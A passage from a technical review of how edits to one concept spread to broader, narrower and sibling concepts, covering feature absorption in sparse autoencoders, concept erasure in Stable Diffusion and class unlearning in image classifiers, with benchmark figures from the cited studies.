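When researchers lengthen the list of features, broad ones tend to split. For example, a single math feature may become separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Feature splitting makes it hard to find a basic level by checking which concepts have features, because a researcher who finds a feature for "dog" but none for "beagle" might find both with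 a longer list.

Chanin and colleagues also described a less obvious problem, which they call feature absorption. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation contains a "starts with S" part and a "short" part. The natural solution is to activate a separate feature for each part, but the autoencoder can also build the S part into the "short" feature's direction and leave the "starts with S" feature off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is lower because only one feature is active. If both parts have length 1 and are orthogonal, the penalty is 2 with separate features and about 1.41, the length of their sum, with the merged feature. The parent feature, "starts with S", then responds to words that start with S, except "short".

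To test whether the hierarchy causes this, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoders recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the autoencoders' feature for the parent stayed off whenever the child was present.

They found the same thing in Gemma. A feature that seemed to detect words starting with S stayed off for "short", and the feature for "short" supplied the first-letter information instead. Switching off the "short" feature made the model worse at identifying that letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the S part from the feature's direction. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in those with more features or stronger sparsity.

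Suppose a developer switches off the "weapon" feature, and the autoencoder also has a "machete" feature that has absorbed the weapon part. The edit doesn't affect machetes, because the "weapon" feature was already off for them. Weapons without such a feature do lose their weapon part. The edit therefore spreads down to some members and not others, depending on which have features of their own. If common members are more likely to have them, the edit might miss typical weapons such as guns, which one would expect it to affect first. This is a guess, since Chanin and colleagues studied spelling rather than meaning. A general direction for harmfulness, with narrower directions for particular harms below it, would have the same weakness if it came from an autoencoder.

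### When one feature covers a whole family

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also use the term "absorption", but for nearly the reverse case, in which the children lose their separate features and only the parent's remains. They calculated when this should happen. In their setup, apples, bananas and pears share a fruit direction of length 1, and each adds an orthogonal part of its own with length α. Suppose an input contains k of these fruits and each active feature costs λ, however active it is. Separate features reconstruct the input perfectly and cost λk. A single fruit feature costs only λ but loses the fruits' own parts, which adds an error of α²k. The single feature is therefore cheaper when

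$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

Zhang and colleagues call this threshold a phase boundary. With α² = 0.5, the boundary is 0.75 for three fruits and 1 for two. There is no threshold for one fruit, because that fruit's own feature carries the same penalty as the general fruit feature and leaves no error. Most sentences about a machete mention no other weapon, so the boundary may matter mainly for texts that mention several members of a category.

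On artificial data, the boundary predicted the switch to within 15 percent in all 30 settings. This test compared the calculated losses of the two options, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Autoencoders trained on such data came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

They then tested families of WordNet words in Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family, they measured how much better the autoencoder's features matched the family's shared direction than its members' directions. This gap should be smaller for families with a higher boundary. After they controlled for family size, the rank correlation between boundary and gap was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On new families, it was −0.61 and −0.91. The result did not hold for families with randomly swapped members.

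The researchers had preregistered a different measure, but it gave a correlation of +0.41, the opposite of the prediction, and they traced the problem to family size. They developed the replacement on one set of families and settled its final form before testing it on the others, which makes the later result more credible. Still, they calculated the family direction differently at the two layers, and the layer-6 version of the measure didn't clearly beat random groupings at layer 11.

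The correlations also test less of the theory than they seem to. For a fixed family size, the boundary depends only on α², which measures how much the members differ. The result therefore mainly shows that families with similar members have more family-like features. The study didn't compare families at different category levels.

Zhang and colleagues also steered the model by adding a family's direction at layer 6, which raised its score for the parent word, relative to alternatives, by 0.052. Adding a child's direction raised the score by the same amount, so steering again failed to separate the parent from its children. Removing the family direction lowered the score by only 0.009. The removal result is more relevant to safety edits, which usually remove concepts.

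### A fault in the tool or in the model

The evidence mostly suggests that absorption is a property of the autoencoder rather than the model. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, the underlying features were clean, and the gaps came from the sparsity penalty. In Gemma, a probe trained on the same activations recognized "short" as a word starting with S, and the model could spell it. Zhang and colleagues point out that autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can break them down in inconsistent ways. A model may therefore still represent machetes as weapons even if an autoencoder's "weapon" feature is off for them.

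The fault does matter, though, to a developer whose edit relies on the faulty tool. Switching off a feature misses the same cases that the feature misses. A direction from a probe should miss fewer, because the probe learns from labeled examples of every kind of weapon. But a direction that detects a concept well may do little to change the output. In Gangloff's models, the vector for a mathematical concept was nearly orthogonal to the direction that most strongly made the model write the concept's name.

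Another option is to find the child features that contain part of the parent's direction and remove that part from each of them as well. Chanin and colleagues did this with "short" to locate the information about its first letter. For weapons, this would mean checking the features for guns, machetes and every other kind of weapon separately, because switching off the parent feature doesn't show which of them have absorbed it.

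## Erasing broad and narrow concepts from image generators

Image generators offer the most direct evidence on how far an edit spreads, because researchers can erase a concept by name, prompt the edited model for related things and count how many still appear. Most of these studies edit Stable Diffusion, an open model released in 2022. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, predicting at each step which part of the current image is noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and the model's cross-attention layers use those vectors to shape each prediction.

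### How an edit attaches to a prompt

Two widely used erasure methods, ESD and UCE, both come from Rohit Gandikota and colleagues. ESD fine-tunes the model. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe the principle behind it and similar methods: the edited model should respond to the erased concept as the original model responded to some harmless target. Training therefore reduces

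$$\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(c)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2$$

where ε(c) is the noise that a model predicts for the prompt c, and t is the target. If c is "car" and t is an empty prompt, the edited model learns to treat a request for a car as if the user had typed nothing. (ESD goes a little further and also pushes the prediction away from what "car" used to produce.) The developer supplies only the word. Training uses no photographs of cars and no list of kinds of car.

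UCE leaves most of the network alone and changes only the cross-attention weights, which it calculates in one step. Suppose the matrix W turns a text vector into information for the image. The developer wants the vector c for the erased concept to produce what the target's vector t used to produce, while changing W as little as possible. In the simplest version, which UCE extends, the new matrix W′ minimizes

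$$\lVert W'c-Wt\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert^2$$

where λ sets the penalty for changing the weights. Solving this gives the effect of the edit on any other text vector x:

$$W'x-Wx=\frac{c\cdot x}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\,(Wt-Wc)$$

The part in parentheses is the shift that the developer wanted for the erased concept. Every other word gets the same shift, scaled in proportion to the inner product of its text vector with c. If the vectors have length 1 and λ is small, a word with a similarity of 0.8 gets about 80 percent of the shift. This is the same inner-product rule as in the linear models, and it is exact for the output of this layer, however large the edit. But the spread depends on similarity between text vectors, so the edit could affect something that looks nothing like the erased concept. UCE also lets the developer list concepts whose outputs should stay the same, which reduces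 the spread to them.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured about four seconds of computing time per concept for UCE, the closed-form method, and 53 minutes for ESD.

Both methods attach the edit to a piece of text, so its effect on broader or narrower categories depends on how the model encodes their names. The encoding of "a red car" includes a vector for "car" that "red" alters only slightly, so an edit to "car" should affect that prompt strongly. The encoding of "a car" has no vector for "vehicle", so an edit to "vehicle" can affect that prompt only to the extent that the model encodes the two words similarly.

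### Broad names and their members

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, on a benchmark called Side Effect Evaluation, which covers 79 everyday objects in 11 broad groups, or superclasses. Each prompt names one object and may add a size, a color and a material, with three options for each. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They generated four images per prompt, then checked what the images showed using three question-answering models and CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

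In one experiment, they erased the name of a superclass, asked for its members and checked whether the images still showed something from that superclass. These are the scores from CLIP:

| Erased superclass | Some of its members | Unedited model | After erasure, six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | car, bus, boat | 96% | 92–95% |
| Animal | bird, dog, giraffe | 93% | 90–95% |
| Furniture | chair, couch, bed | 97% | 89–97% |
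| Food | apple, pizza, cake | 94% | 88–94% |
| Appliance | oven, toaster, sink | 91% | 88–91% |
| Outdoor | bench, stop sign | 91% | 89–93% |
| Sports | kite, skis, frisbee | 88% | 81–85% |
| Electronic | laptop, cell phone | 86% | 79–81% |
| Accessory | tie, umbrella, suitcase | 92% | 75–82% |
| Indoor | book, vase, teddy bear | 86% | 57–62% |
| Kitchen | fork, cup, bowl | 95% | 59–66% |

Erasing "vehicle" hardly affected requests for cars and buses, and the same was true of the other ordinary superordinates: animal, furniture, food and appliance. The two largest drops were for "kitchen" and "indoor", which are places rather than kinds of thing. That may be partly due to the scoring. If erasing "kitchen" removed the kitchen from the background, a picture of a fork would match the label "kitchen" less well, even if the fork itself was unchanged. ("Outdoor" is also a place, though, and its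 score barely moved.)

The results are very different for the erase set, Saha and colleagues' term for the erased concept and everything below it in their hierarchy. The edits reduced accuracy on this set from about 92 percent to between 23 and 35 percent, depending on the method and the checking model. Saha and colleagues don't list the targets behind this average, but the targets appear to be single objects, not superclasses. Their sample erase set, for "cup", consists entirely of phrases such as "red cup" and "small wooden cup", and their appendix compares the scores of individual objects with the average.

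Erasing "car" removes most red cars, while erasing "vehicle" removes almost no cars. The two scores aren't on the same scale, so the gap doesn't by itself show that models store knowledge at the basic level or that edits there spread downward better. In the superclass test, a bus drawn in response to a request for a car still counts as a vehicle. The object test is stricter and counts an image only if it shows the requested object. This difference in scoring must account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the edited models in the published examples still draw the bicycles, pizzas and dining tables that the prompts asked for.

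Results also varied widely between objects and methods, which the averages don't show. After UCE erased "car", the model still produced cars for 35 percent of the prompts, compared with 81 percent after SPM, a method that trains small add-on modules. Fork, bed and toaster had the lowest scores after erasure, but the unedited model scored only about 38 percent on them, so they may look easy to erase mainly because the model was already bad at drawing them.

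### The shared-word confound

The two experiments differ most obviously in wording. "Red car" contains the erased word "car", but "car" doesn't contain the erased word "vehicle". If edits affected only prompts that contain the erased word, we would see the same gap whatever the category levels were.

The bottom level of this benchmark also isn't a subordinate level in the psychologists' sense. You can infer several things about a car from a subordinate such as "convertible", but only its color from "red car", which barely counts as a category by the logic of category utility. The benchmark therefore compares a real step down the hierarchy, from "vehicle" to "car", with the addition of an adjective, from "car" to "red car".

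An edit may not spread to a prompt that contains the erased word, even if the prompt only adds adjectives to it. Saha and colleagues found that erasure weakened as prompts added more attributes to the erased object. In one of their examples, every method removed "a bird" but still produced a red bird. The leftover adjectives also often changed another object in the image, so an edit can evidently suppress the noun without suppressing the rest of the phrase. After an edit to "bench", for example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. Across all such prompts, the second object took on the erased object's attribute in 52 to 62 percent of images, up from about 36 percent before the edits.

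To separate wording from category level, we need real subordinates whose names don't contain the erased word. Amara and colleagues happen to provide a few. Their benchmark, EraseBench, tests five methods on Stable Diffusion: ESD, UCE, MACE (which combines fine-tuning with a closed-form step), and AdvUnlearn and Receler, both of which train against difficult prompts. After erasing "cat", they tested "tabby" and "British shorthair". After erasing "goat" and "seal", they tested names such as "Boer goat" and "fur seal", which do contain the erased word. The next table divides each kind's score after the edit by its score before, and averages the results:

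| Method | Names without the erased word (2 cats) | Names with the erased word (3 goats, 3 seals) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 64% | 65% |
| ESD | 45% | 48% |
| MACE | 34% | 35% |
| AdvUnlearn | 30% | 21% |
| Receler | 10% | 8% |

The two columns are almost the same for four of the five methods. Tabbies disappeared about as often as Boer goats, although only "Boer goat" contains the erased word. This is a weak test, with eight names and three erased animals, but it counts against the idea that edits spread to narrower concepts only through shared words.

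The scores also have a problem. The classifier recognized "seal" more often after ESD, UCE and MACE had supposedly erased it (67 to 74 percent of images) than in the original model's images (53 percent). This may be because the classifier had to choose between "seal" and particular kinds of seal. If so, an image that lost the details of a fur seal but still showed a seal could count as a successful erasure of "fur seal". The results also vary in ways that neither words nor category levels explain. For example, AdvUnlearn's edit to "cat" reduced tabbies to 19 percent but left kittens at 87 percent.

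Still, we can compare two steps from a broader concept to a narrower one where the names share no word: from "cat" to "tabby" and from "vehicle" to "car". UCE's edit to "cat" reduced the score for tabbies from 99 to 56 percent, while its edit to "vehicle" reduced the score for vehicles only from 96 to 94 percent. The two benchmarks used the same base model but different scoring, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. If the difference is real, a basic-level advantage could explain it. Another possible explanation is that the text vector for "tabby" is closer to the one for "cat" than the vector for "car" is to the one for "vehicle", since nearly every text about tabbies is about cats, whereas people write about cars without thinking of vehicles in general.

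A proper test would vary the category level and the wording separately. Researchers could erase "dog" and test both "guide dog" and "beagle", then erase "animal" and test both "farm animal" and "dog". They would also need to match the pairs for similarity and the edits for strength. Saha and colleagues plotted their results against the similarity of text vectors and found that erasure was weaker for less similar prompts, but they didn't compare category levels at the same similarity.

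### Spread to siblings

Edits clearly spread to related concepts. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup", the score for wine glasses fell from 91 percent to between 41 and 48 percent, depending on the method, even though the two names share no words.

EraseBench was designed to measure this kind of spread. One group of edits erases common animal names, such as "cat", "dog" and "horse", and tests similar animals, such as tigers, wolves and donkeys. Another, which Amara and colleagues call "subset-superset", erases mostly narrower concepts, such as "goldfish", "latte" and "cocker spaniel". Despite its name, it tests almost entirely siblings. (The paper mentions koi as a sibling of goldfish, but the list of tested concepts has guppies and clownfish.) The siblings in the second group suffered more:

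| | Common animals erased: score for similar animals | "Subset-superset" concepts erased: score for siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85% | 92% |
| MACE | 66% | 67% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64% | 60% |
| Receler | 65% | 37% |

These three methods reduced the scores by 19 to 21 points in the animal group. In the subset-superset group, MACE reduced them by 25 points, AdvUnlearn by 32 and Receler by 55. The edits were about equally effective in the two groups, leaving 8 to 16 percent of the erased animals and 4 to 14 percent of the erased subset-superset concepts.

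This is the pattern we would expect if narrow edits spread sideways more than broad ones, but the groups differ in too many other ways to show it. The first contains only animals, and the second also has drinks, fruit, musical instruments and a gemstone. The siblings in the second group are often much closer to each other, as lemons are to limes and crocodiles to alligators. In the first group, the "similar" animals for "spider" include centipedes and beetles. Nor are the levels cleanly separated, because "lemon" is as much a basic-level name as "cat" is. (The list also pairs "emerald" with "violin", presumably by mistake.)

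Results for single concepts vary more than the group averages do. After MACE erased "goldfish", the score for guppies fell from 65 to 24 percent, while the score for clownfish fell only from 100 to 96 percent. Guppies and clownfish are equally close to goldfish in a simple hierarchy of fish. Clownfish look more distinctive, and the original model was much better at drawing them. Either fact might explain why their score fell less.

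A third group of edits involved things that people often mention together, such as lock and key or sun and moon. These edits suggest that spread doesn't require a shared category. When MACE erased "lock", the score for keys fell from 98 to 50 percent, about as steep a drop as the one for panthers when it erased "cat" (84 to 45). A key isn't a kind of lock and doesn't look like one, but we would expect this drop if the edit spreads through text vectors, because the two words often appear together. A developer who checked only the siblings in a category hierarchy would miss this effect.

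UCE seems to do much less damage. In the animal group, it lowered the score for similar animals by only two points. But it also left the erased animal recognizable in 42 percent of images, so the edit may have spread less because it was weaker. The same trade-off appeared when Amara and colleagues added tigers and panthers to the list of concepts that an edit to "cat" should preserve. Images of the protected animals improved, but as the list grew, the model gradually began generating cats again. Listing unrelated things, such as houses and boats, had no effect on the quality of the similar animals.

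It's less clear how erasing a concept affects unrelated ones. In EraseBench, all five methods still produced hot air balloons and houses every time after erasing "cat", "goat" or "seal". But Saha and colleagues found that the average score for prompts outside the erased concept, most of which describe unrelated objects, fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 68 percent. These prompts may be easier to disrupt than "a house" because they contain long strings of attributes, but this is a guess.

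EraseBench's sensitive concepts include "gun". Erasing it should also remove "firearm" but preserve "weapon", so this edit would test whether erasure spreads upward from a member to its category. Amara and colleagues report only a combined score for this edit and several others, so the result for "weapon" isn't known.

### What to put in place of an erased concept

Developers have to decide what the model should produce instead of the erased concept. A hierarchy suggests using the concept's parent, so a request for an English springer spaniel could produce an unspecified dog. Bui and colleagues compared this with other choices, using 25 ImageNet categories in five groups, such as five dog breeds and five large road vehicles. For each category, they generated 500 images before and after an edit and counted an image as correct if a classifier's top five guesses included the right label.

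Bui and colleagues first used the empty prompt as the target. Erasing "English springer" this way removed the breed completely and sharply reduced the four other breeds, but left the vehicles, instruments and buildings mostly unaffected, except for oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells). The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60 to 80 percent of the time, and any edit damaged them. They also erased "gun", which had little effect on the 25 categories, but none of those is a weapon.

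Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Cosine similarity can't explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions, but the closed-form rule can, because the size of the shift depends on which concept the developer erases and what replaces it. A poorly learned concept such as "oboe" may also be more sensitive to a shift of the same size.

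For one concept in each group, Bui and colleagues then compared seven targets: a synonym, two siblings, the parent, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The synonym caused the least damage to other concepts, but also did the least to erase the original one. Unrelated targets did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In all five groups, the best choice was a close sibling, such as a Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck. The parent was a worse choice because redirecting "English springer" to "dog" still damaged the other breeds, and in some groups the parent also erased the original concept slightly less reliably.

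The sibling's advantage makes sense if the damage depends on how far the edit has to move the model's output, since a close sibling requires only a small shift. The parent's poor result is more surprising, because in the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, replacing a concept with its parent removes only what the concept adds and should leave its siblings alone. "Dog" may have done poorly because it isn't the immediate parent. English springers and Clumber spaniels are both spaniels, and the word "dog" leaves out what spaniels have in common. "Spaniel" might have been a better target, but Bui and colleagues didn't include it in this comparison.

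They built a method that searches for a target during training instead of relying on a hierarchy. It looks for a concept that is clearly different from the erased one but that the edit would otherwise damage, and it can also blend several concepts. On a newer version of Stable Diffusion, they erased five classes at once and tested five others. The classifier still recognized the other five in 83 percent of images, compared with 75 percent for ESD, and the new method also erased the first five slightly better. A developer may therefore be able to find good targets by measuring what an edit affects, without knowing any concept's category level.

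### Methods that build in a hierarchy

If erasing "vehicle" doesn't reliably remove cars, a developer can erase the kinds of vehicle one by one. Saha and colleagues tested erasing combinations of an attribute and an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch". They found that erasing the combinations one after another removed couches much better than erasing them all at once.

However, erasing a long list of concepts damages the rest of the model. In *DyME*, Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025) used MACE to make a model forget different numbers of classes from CIFAR-100, a standard set of 100 kinds of object. The unedited model scored 91 percent on the other classes. That score fell to 78 percent with five classes erased and to 15 percent with 20 erased.

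DyME erases concepts by training a separate adapter (a small set of additional weights) for each one and switching on only those that a request needs. If a user asks for Mickey Mouse, the adapters for other Disney characters stay off. Adapters for similar concepts tend to change the model's activations in the same directions, so they interfere with each other when used together. When two CIFAR-100 concepts had to be erased at once, at least one still appeared in 40 percent of images. Training the adapters to act in orthogonal directions reduced this to 2 percent.

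Liu and colleagues also tested DyME on a three-level hierarchy of 300 fictional characters from 73 series and 27 brands. An unwanted character still appeared in 7.5 percent of images for single characters, 4.5 to 17.5 percent for series and 6.5 to 51 percent for brands. The higher figures are for the series and brands with the most characters.

The apparent difficulty of erasing broader concepts seems to come more from their number of characters than from their level. Small brands were erased slightly more successfully than single characters, and much more successfully than large series. Some of this effect is inevitable under the scoring, because an image counts as a failure if it contains any character from the group. In the largest group, which has 62 characters, about half of the images would fail if each character had an independent chance of just over 1 percent of appearing. DyME also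 averages the predictions of all the active adapters, which may weaken each one in a large group. It erases a brand by combining the adapters for its characters, so the test doesn't show how an edit to the word "Disney" would spread.

Erasing many narrow concepts can also damage the broader concept they belong to. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show that after several existing methods erased 30 celebrities or 30 kinds of bird, the models could no longer produce coherent images of a person or a bird. Each edit presumably removes a little of what the narrow concepts have in common, and the losses add up.

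Tu and colleagues group the erased concepts under a shared parent and train one adapter per group. The adapter adds ABh to a layer's output, where h is a text vector and A and B are matrices. They fix B in advance so that Bh is close to zero for text that describes the parent, then train only A. The edit should therefore hardly affect a parent prompt such as "a bird", whatever values A takes. This resembles the edit suggested by Park's geometry.

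Protecting the parent concept helped, but grouping made little difference to what the edit removed. With one adapter per group, a classifier still recognized the erased concepts in 5.8 percent of images, compared with 6.0 percent with one adapter per concept. For concepts that the edit should have preserved, the figures were 72.9 and 72.5 percent. Grouping mainly saved storage, since separate adapters needed four times as many parameters. Removing both the grouping and the parent's protection lowered the score for preserved concepts to 67.8 percent and made images of the parents match their prompts less well.

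Tu and colleagues also compared two versions of ESD. One changes only the cross-attention layers, which take in the prompt, and the other changes the remaining layers. After mass erasure, 52.5 percent of the objects meant to be preserved were still recognizable with the first version, but only 7.6 percent were with the second. This fits the idea that text-bound edits spread less, but the second version also erased its targets more thoroughly, so the gap could again be due to a difference in strength.

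The most recent of these methods uses different category levels for different jobs. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) steer the model while it generates an image, without changing its weights. They divide each harmful concept into families, such as blood, brutal actions and weaponry for violence. Each family has its own keywords, example images and harmless alternatives.

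The method decides whether to step in by averaging the keywords for the whole concept and checking whether the image is developing in that direction. It decides what to change by finding the regions of the image that match a particular family, then steers them away from that family and toward its harmless alternative. Kil and colleagues argue that an average over the whole concept works for detection but is too vague for steering, because blood and weapons look nothing alike. The averaged edit to "animal" in the invented world of eight items had the same problem.

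On tests of sexual, violent and other harmful content, this method did better than every other method that leaves the weights unchanged, and about as well as those that change them. These comparisons don't show how much the families contributed, because the method also adds example images, targets particular regions and supplies a harmless alternative for each family.

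## Removing classes and subclasses from image classifiers

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so the wording of a prompt can't affect whether an edit succeeds. Small classifiers also take little compute to train, so researchers can train a new one without the unwanted pictures and judge the edited classifier against it. Doing the same with an image generator would take far too much compute.

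Most of the studies here use CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes of small photographs fall into 20 superclasses of five. Neither set of labels matches the basic level throughout. The table sorts some of them by the names that students treated as basic in the 1976 experiments, or by analogy with those names:

| Superclass | Its classes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark, trout | basic, divided into subordinates |
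| Trees | maple, oak, palm, pine, willow | basic, divided into subordinates |
| Household furniture | bed, chair, couch, table, wardrobe | superordinate, divided into basic categories |
| Household electrical devices | clock, keyboard, lamp, telephone, television | superordinate, divided into basic categories |
| Vehicles 1 | bicycle, bus, motorcycle, pickup truck, train | part of a superordinate, mostly basic categories |
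| People | baby, boy, girl, man, woman | unclear |

Some superclasses, such as "medium-sized mammals", aren't everyday categories. The smaller CIFAR-10 set is simpler because all ten of its classes have basic-level names: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

### When a request doesn't match the labels

What people ask a developer to remove from a model may not match the model's labels. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) studied this mismatch in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*. They trained one network on CIFAR-100's 100 class labels and another of the same design on its 20 superclass labels. They used pictures of boys and girls as the examples to forget. The target was only boys and girls in two of their four cases, and all people, including babies, men and women, in the other two.

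They compared retraining with several unlearning methods. Fine-tuning, in this setting, continues training on everything except the supplied examples. Gradient ascent changes the weights so that the model does worse on those examples. The table shows how many of the target pictures each model still labeled correctly:

| Labels the model learned | Target | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent |
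|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | boys and girls | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 classes | all people | 0% | 58% | 21% |
| 20 superclasses | boys and girls | 88% | 93% | 7% |
| 20 superclasses | all people | 0% | 83% | 6% |

When the labels match the target, as in the first row, both methods come close to retraining. In the second row, fine-tuning leaves 58 percent, about what we would expect if the model forgot boys and girls but kept the other three classes. In the third row, the model retrained without boys and girls still labels 88 percent of them "people" because its training data included babies, men and women. An edit that imitated retraining would therefore change very little here, but gradient ascent changes far too much.

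The averages also show how much gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the other classes of people. In the 100-class model, accuracy on babies, men and women must have fallen to about 35 percent, while the 95 classes outside "people" stayed at 97 percent. In the superclass model, accuracy on babies, men and women fell to about 5 percent, while the other classes stayed at 98 percent. The two networks had the same design and were trained on the same pictures, so the labels probably account for most of the difference.

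One likely reason is that the superclass model has a single output for "people". The quickest way to stop it calling a boy a person is to lower that output, which affects men too. In the 100-class model, "man" has its own output, so any damage to it has to come mainly through features that boys and men share. That damage still removed about two-thirds of the siblings.

Zhu and colleagues found that the closer a group of pictures was to the forgotten ones in the model's representations, the more the model's accuracy on the two groups changed together. They used this finding to build TARF, a method that starts with gradient ascent on the supplied examples, identifies which other classes lose the most accuracy, and treats those as the rest of the target. It then trains the model on the remaining data. In the superclass model, TARF removed all the people and kept test accuracy at 79 percent,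 compared with 80 percent for retraining. However, when the target covers several of the model's classes, the developer has to specify how many to look for.

### What a retrained model still recognizes

Retraining a model without one member of a category tests how well it can classify that member from what it learned about the others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, retraining a 20-superclass model separately without lamps, rockets and pictures of the sea. A model trained on all the data put 74 percent of lamps in the correct superclass, "household electrical devices", compared with 11 percent for the model retrained without lamps.

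Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, provide two more examples, one of them from Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes that they sorted into ten groups:

| Removed class | Superclass | Right superclass before | Right superclass after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | vehicles 2 | 81% | 3% |
| Lamp | household electrical devices | 74% | 11% |
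| Aquarium fish | fish | 90% | 38% |
| Dog | mammals | 89% | 63% |
| Sea | large natural outdoor scenes | 98% | 81% |

The models retrained without dogs or aquarium fish recognized dogs as mammals more easily than aquarium fish as fish. If basic-level categories hold together best, the fish should have been easier. Visual similarity seems to explain the whole table better. The sea looks like the plains and clouds in its superclass, while a rocket looks nothing like the lawn mower or tractor in its superclass. Still, these are only five examples from different models. The original models for dogs and aquarium fish also started from networks pretrained on other pictures, so if the retrained ones did too, they may already have learned something about dogs and fish.

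The figures also show that retraining suits some requests better than others. Someone who wants their photographs deleted can reasonably ask for a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. A developer who wants a model to stop recognizing something dangerous needs more, because a classifier trained without machetes might still label them weapons after seeing knives and swords. For such cases, Cheng, Li and colleagues aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the removed class, regardless of how accurate a retrained model would be.

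Reducing accuracy on the forgotten pictures below that of a retrained model can also reduce accuracy on other pictures. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the JiT method reduced accuracy on the sea to 7 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on everything else from 85 to 51 percent. Their own method, which makes the model less sensitive to changes in the forgotten pictures, stayed within one percentage point of the retrained model on both measures.

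### Damage to the other fish

An average over all the remaining classes can hide serious damage to a few of them. If an edit to "aquarium fish" wiped out the other four kinds of fish, average accuracy on the 99 remaining classes would fall by only about four points. Cheng, Li and colleagues therefore scored the other fish separately from the 95 more distant classes. Their model had learned only the 20 superclass labels, so a trout counted as correct if the model called it a fish. These are the results on test pictures for some of the methods:

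| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Other 95 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Their two-stage method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

All four older methods reduced accuracy more on the other fish than on the distant classes. DELETE removed practically the whole category of fish, while accuracy on the distant classes fell by only three points. This may reflect a sharp boundary around a basic-level category. As with boys and men, the edit could also have lowered a single output that classifying any of these pictures depends on, because they all shared the label "fish".

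A boundary that comes from the label should appear at other category levels too. Cheng, Li and colleagues provide a rough test of this. They used gradient ascent to remove one category from each of two vision transformers. Removing aquarium fish, a subordinate of the basic-level category fish, cut accuracy on other fish from 92 to 15 percent. Removing dogs, a basic-level category within the superordinate mammals, cut accuracy on other mammals from 95 to 17 percent, which is about the same drop. With SCRUB, accuracy fell 13 points on other mammals and only two on other fish. The models learned from different pictures, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that edits spread more easily within a basic-level category.

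The two-stage method shows that an edit can avoid most of the damage. The first stage makes the model worse at recognizing aquarium fish while keeping its performance on the distant classes steady, but the model also loses its ability to recognize the other fish. The second stage trains the model on the other fish again, but removes the part of each weight change that would affect aquarium fish or the distant classes.

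This didn't quite work at first. The average error on aquarium fish stayed the same, but the model began to recognize some of them again. Learning about trout and sharks had presumably helped with the aquarium fish that looked most like them, while even larger errors on the rest kept the average unchanged. The researchers solved this by also keeping the whole distribution of errors close to what it was after the first stage. This constraint reduced the share of aquarium fish that the model recognized in the test pictures from 14 percent to 2 percent.

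The method requires identifying which pictures are at risk. The researchers first chose them by superclass, then chose the pictures whose representations were closest to those of the aquarium fish. The results were comparable, so a developer may be able to protect the right neighbors without a category hierarchy.

Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026), in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, add a calculated pattern to the picture before the model processes it, instead of changing the model's weights. For each subclass, they work out which small changes to a picture would most increase the model's error. To stop a model from recognizing Persian cats but not tabbies, they combine the pattern that harms recognition of Persians with the reverse of the pattern that harms recognition of the other cats, then tune the strength of each.

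ERASE adds the combined pattern only if the model first labels the picture "cat". It therefore leaves pictures of trucks unchanged when the model recognizes them as trucks, and nearly all the risk of side effects is to pictures of other cats. Chakrabarti and Baranwal score these other cats separately and report a better balance of forgetting, retention and speed than the methods they compared ERASE with. But the model itself can still recognize Persian cats, so anyone who can run it without the added pattern can undo the removal.

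### Tigers, lions and a possible boundary

The damage to the other fish doesn't show whether category or similarity matters, because those fish were both in the same category as the removed one and similar to it. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer, 2026) comes closer to separating the two by measuring the damage to many classes at different distances from the removed one. It used 26 classes of objects, each shown in photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings.

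Their model assigns a number called an energy to every pairing of a picture and a label, and outputs the label with the lowest energy. To remove sketches of tigers, the researchers raised the energy of those sketches when paired with "tiger". They also added a term that spreads the forgetting to other pictures in proportion to their similarity to the sketches, as measured by DINOv2, a separate vision model.

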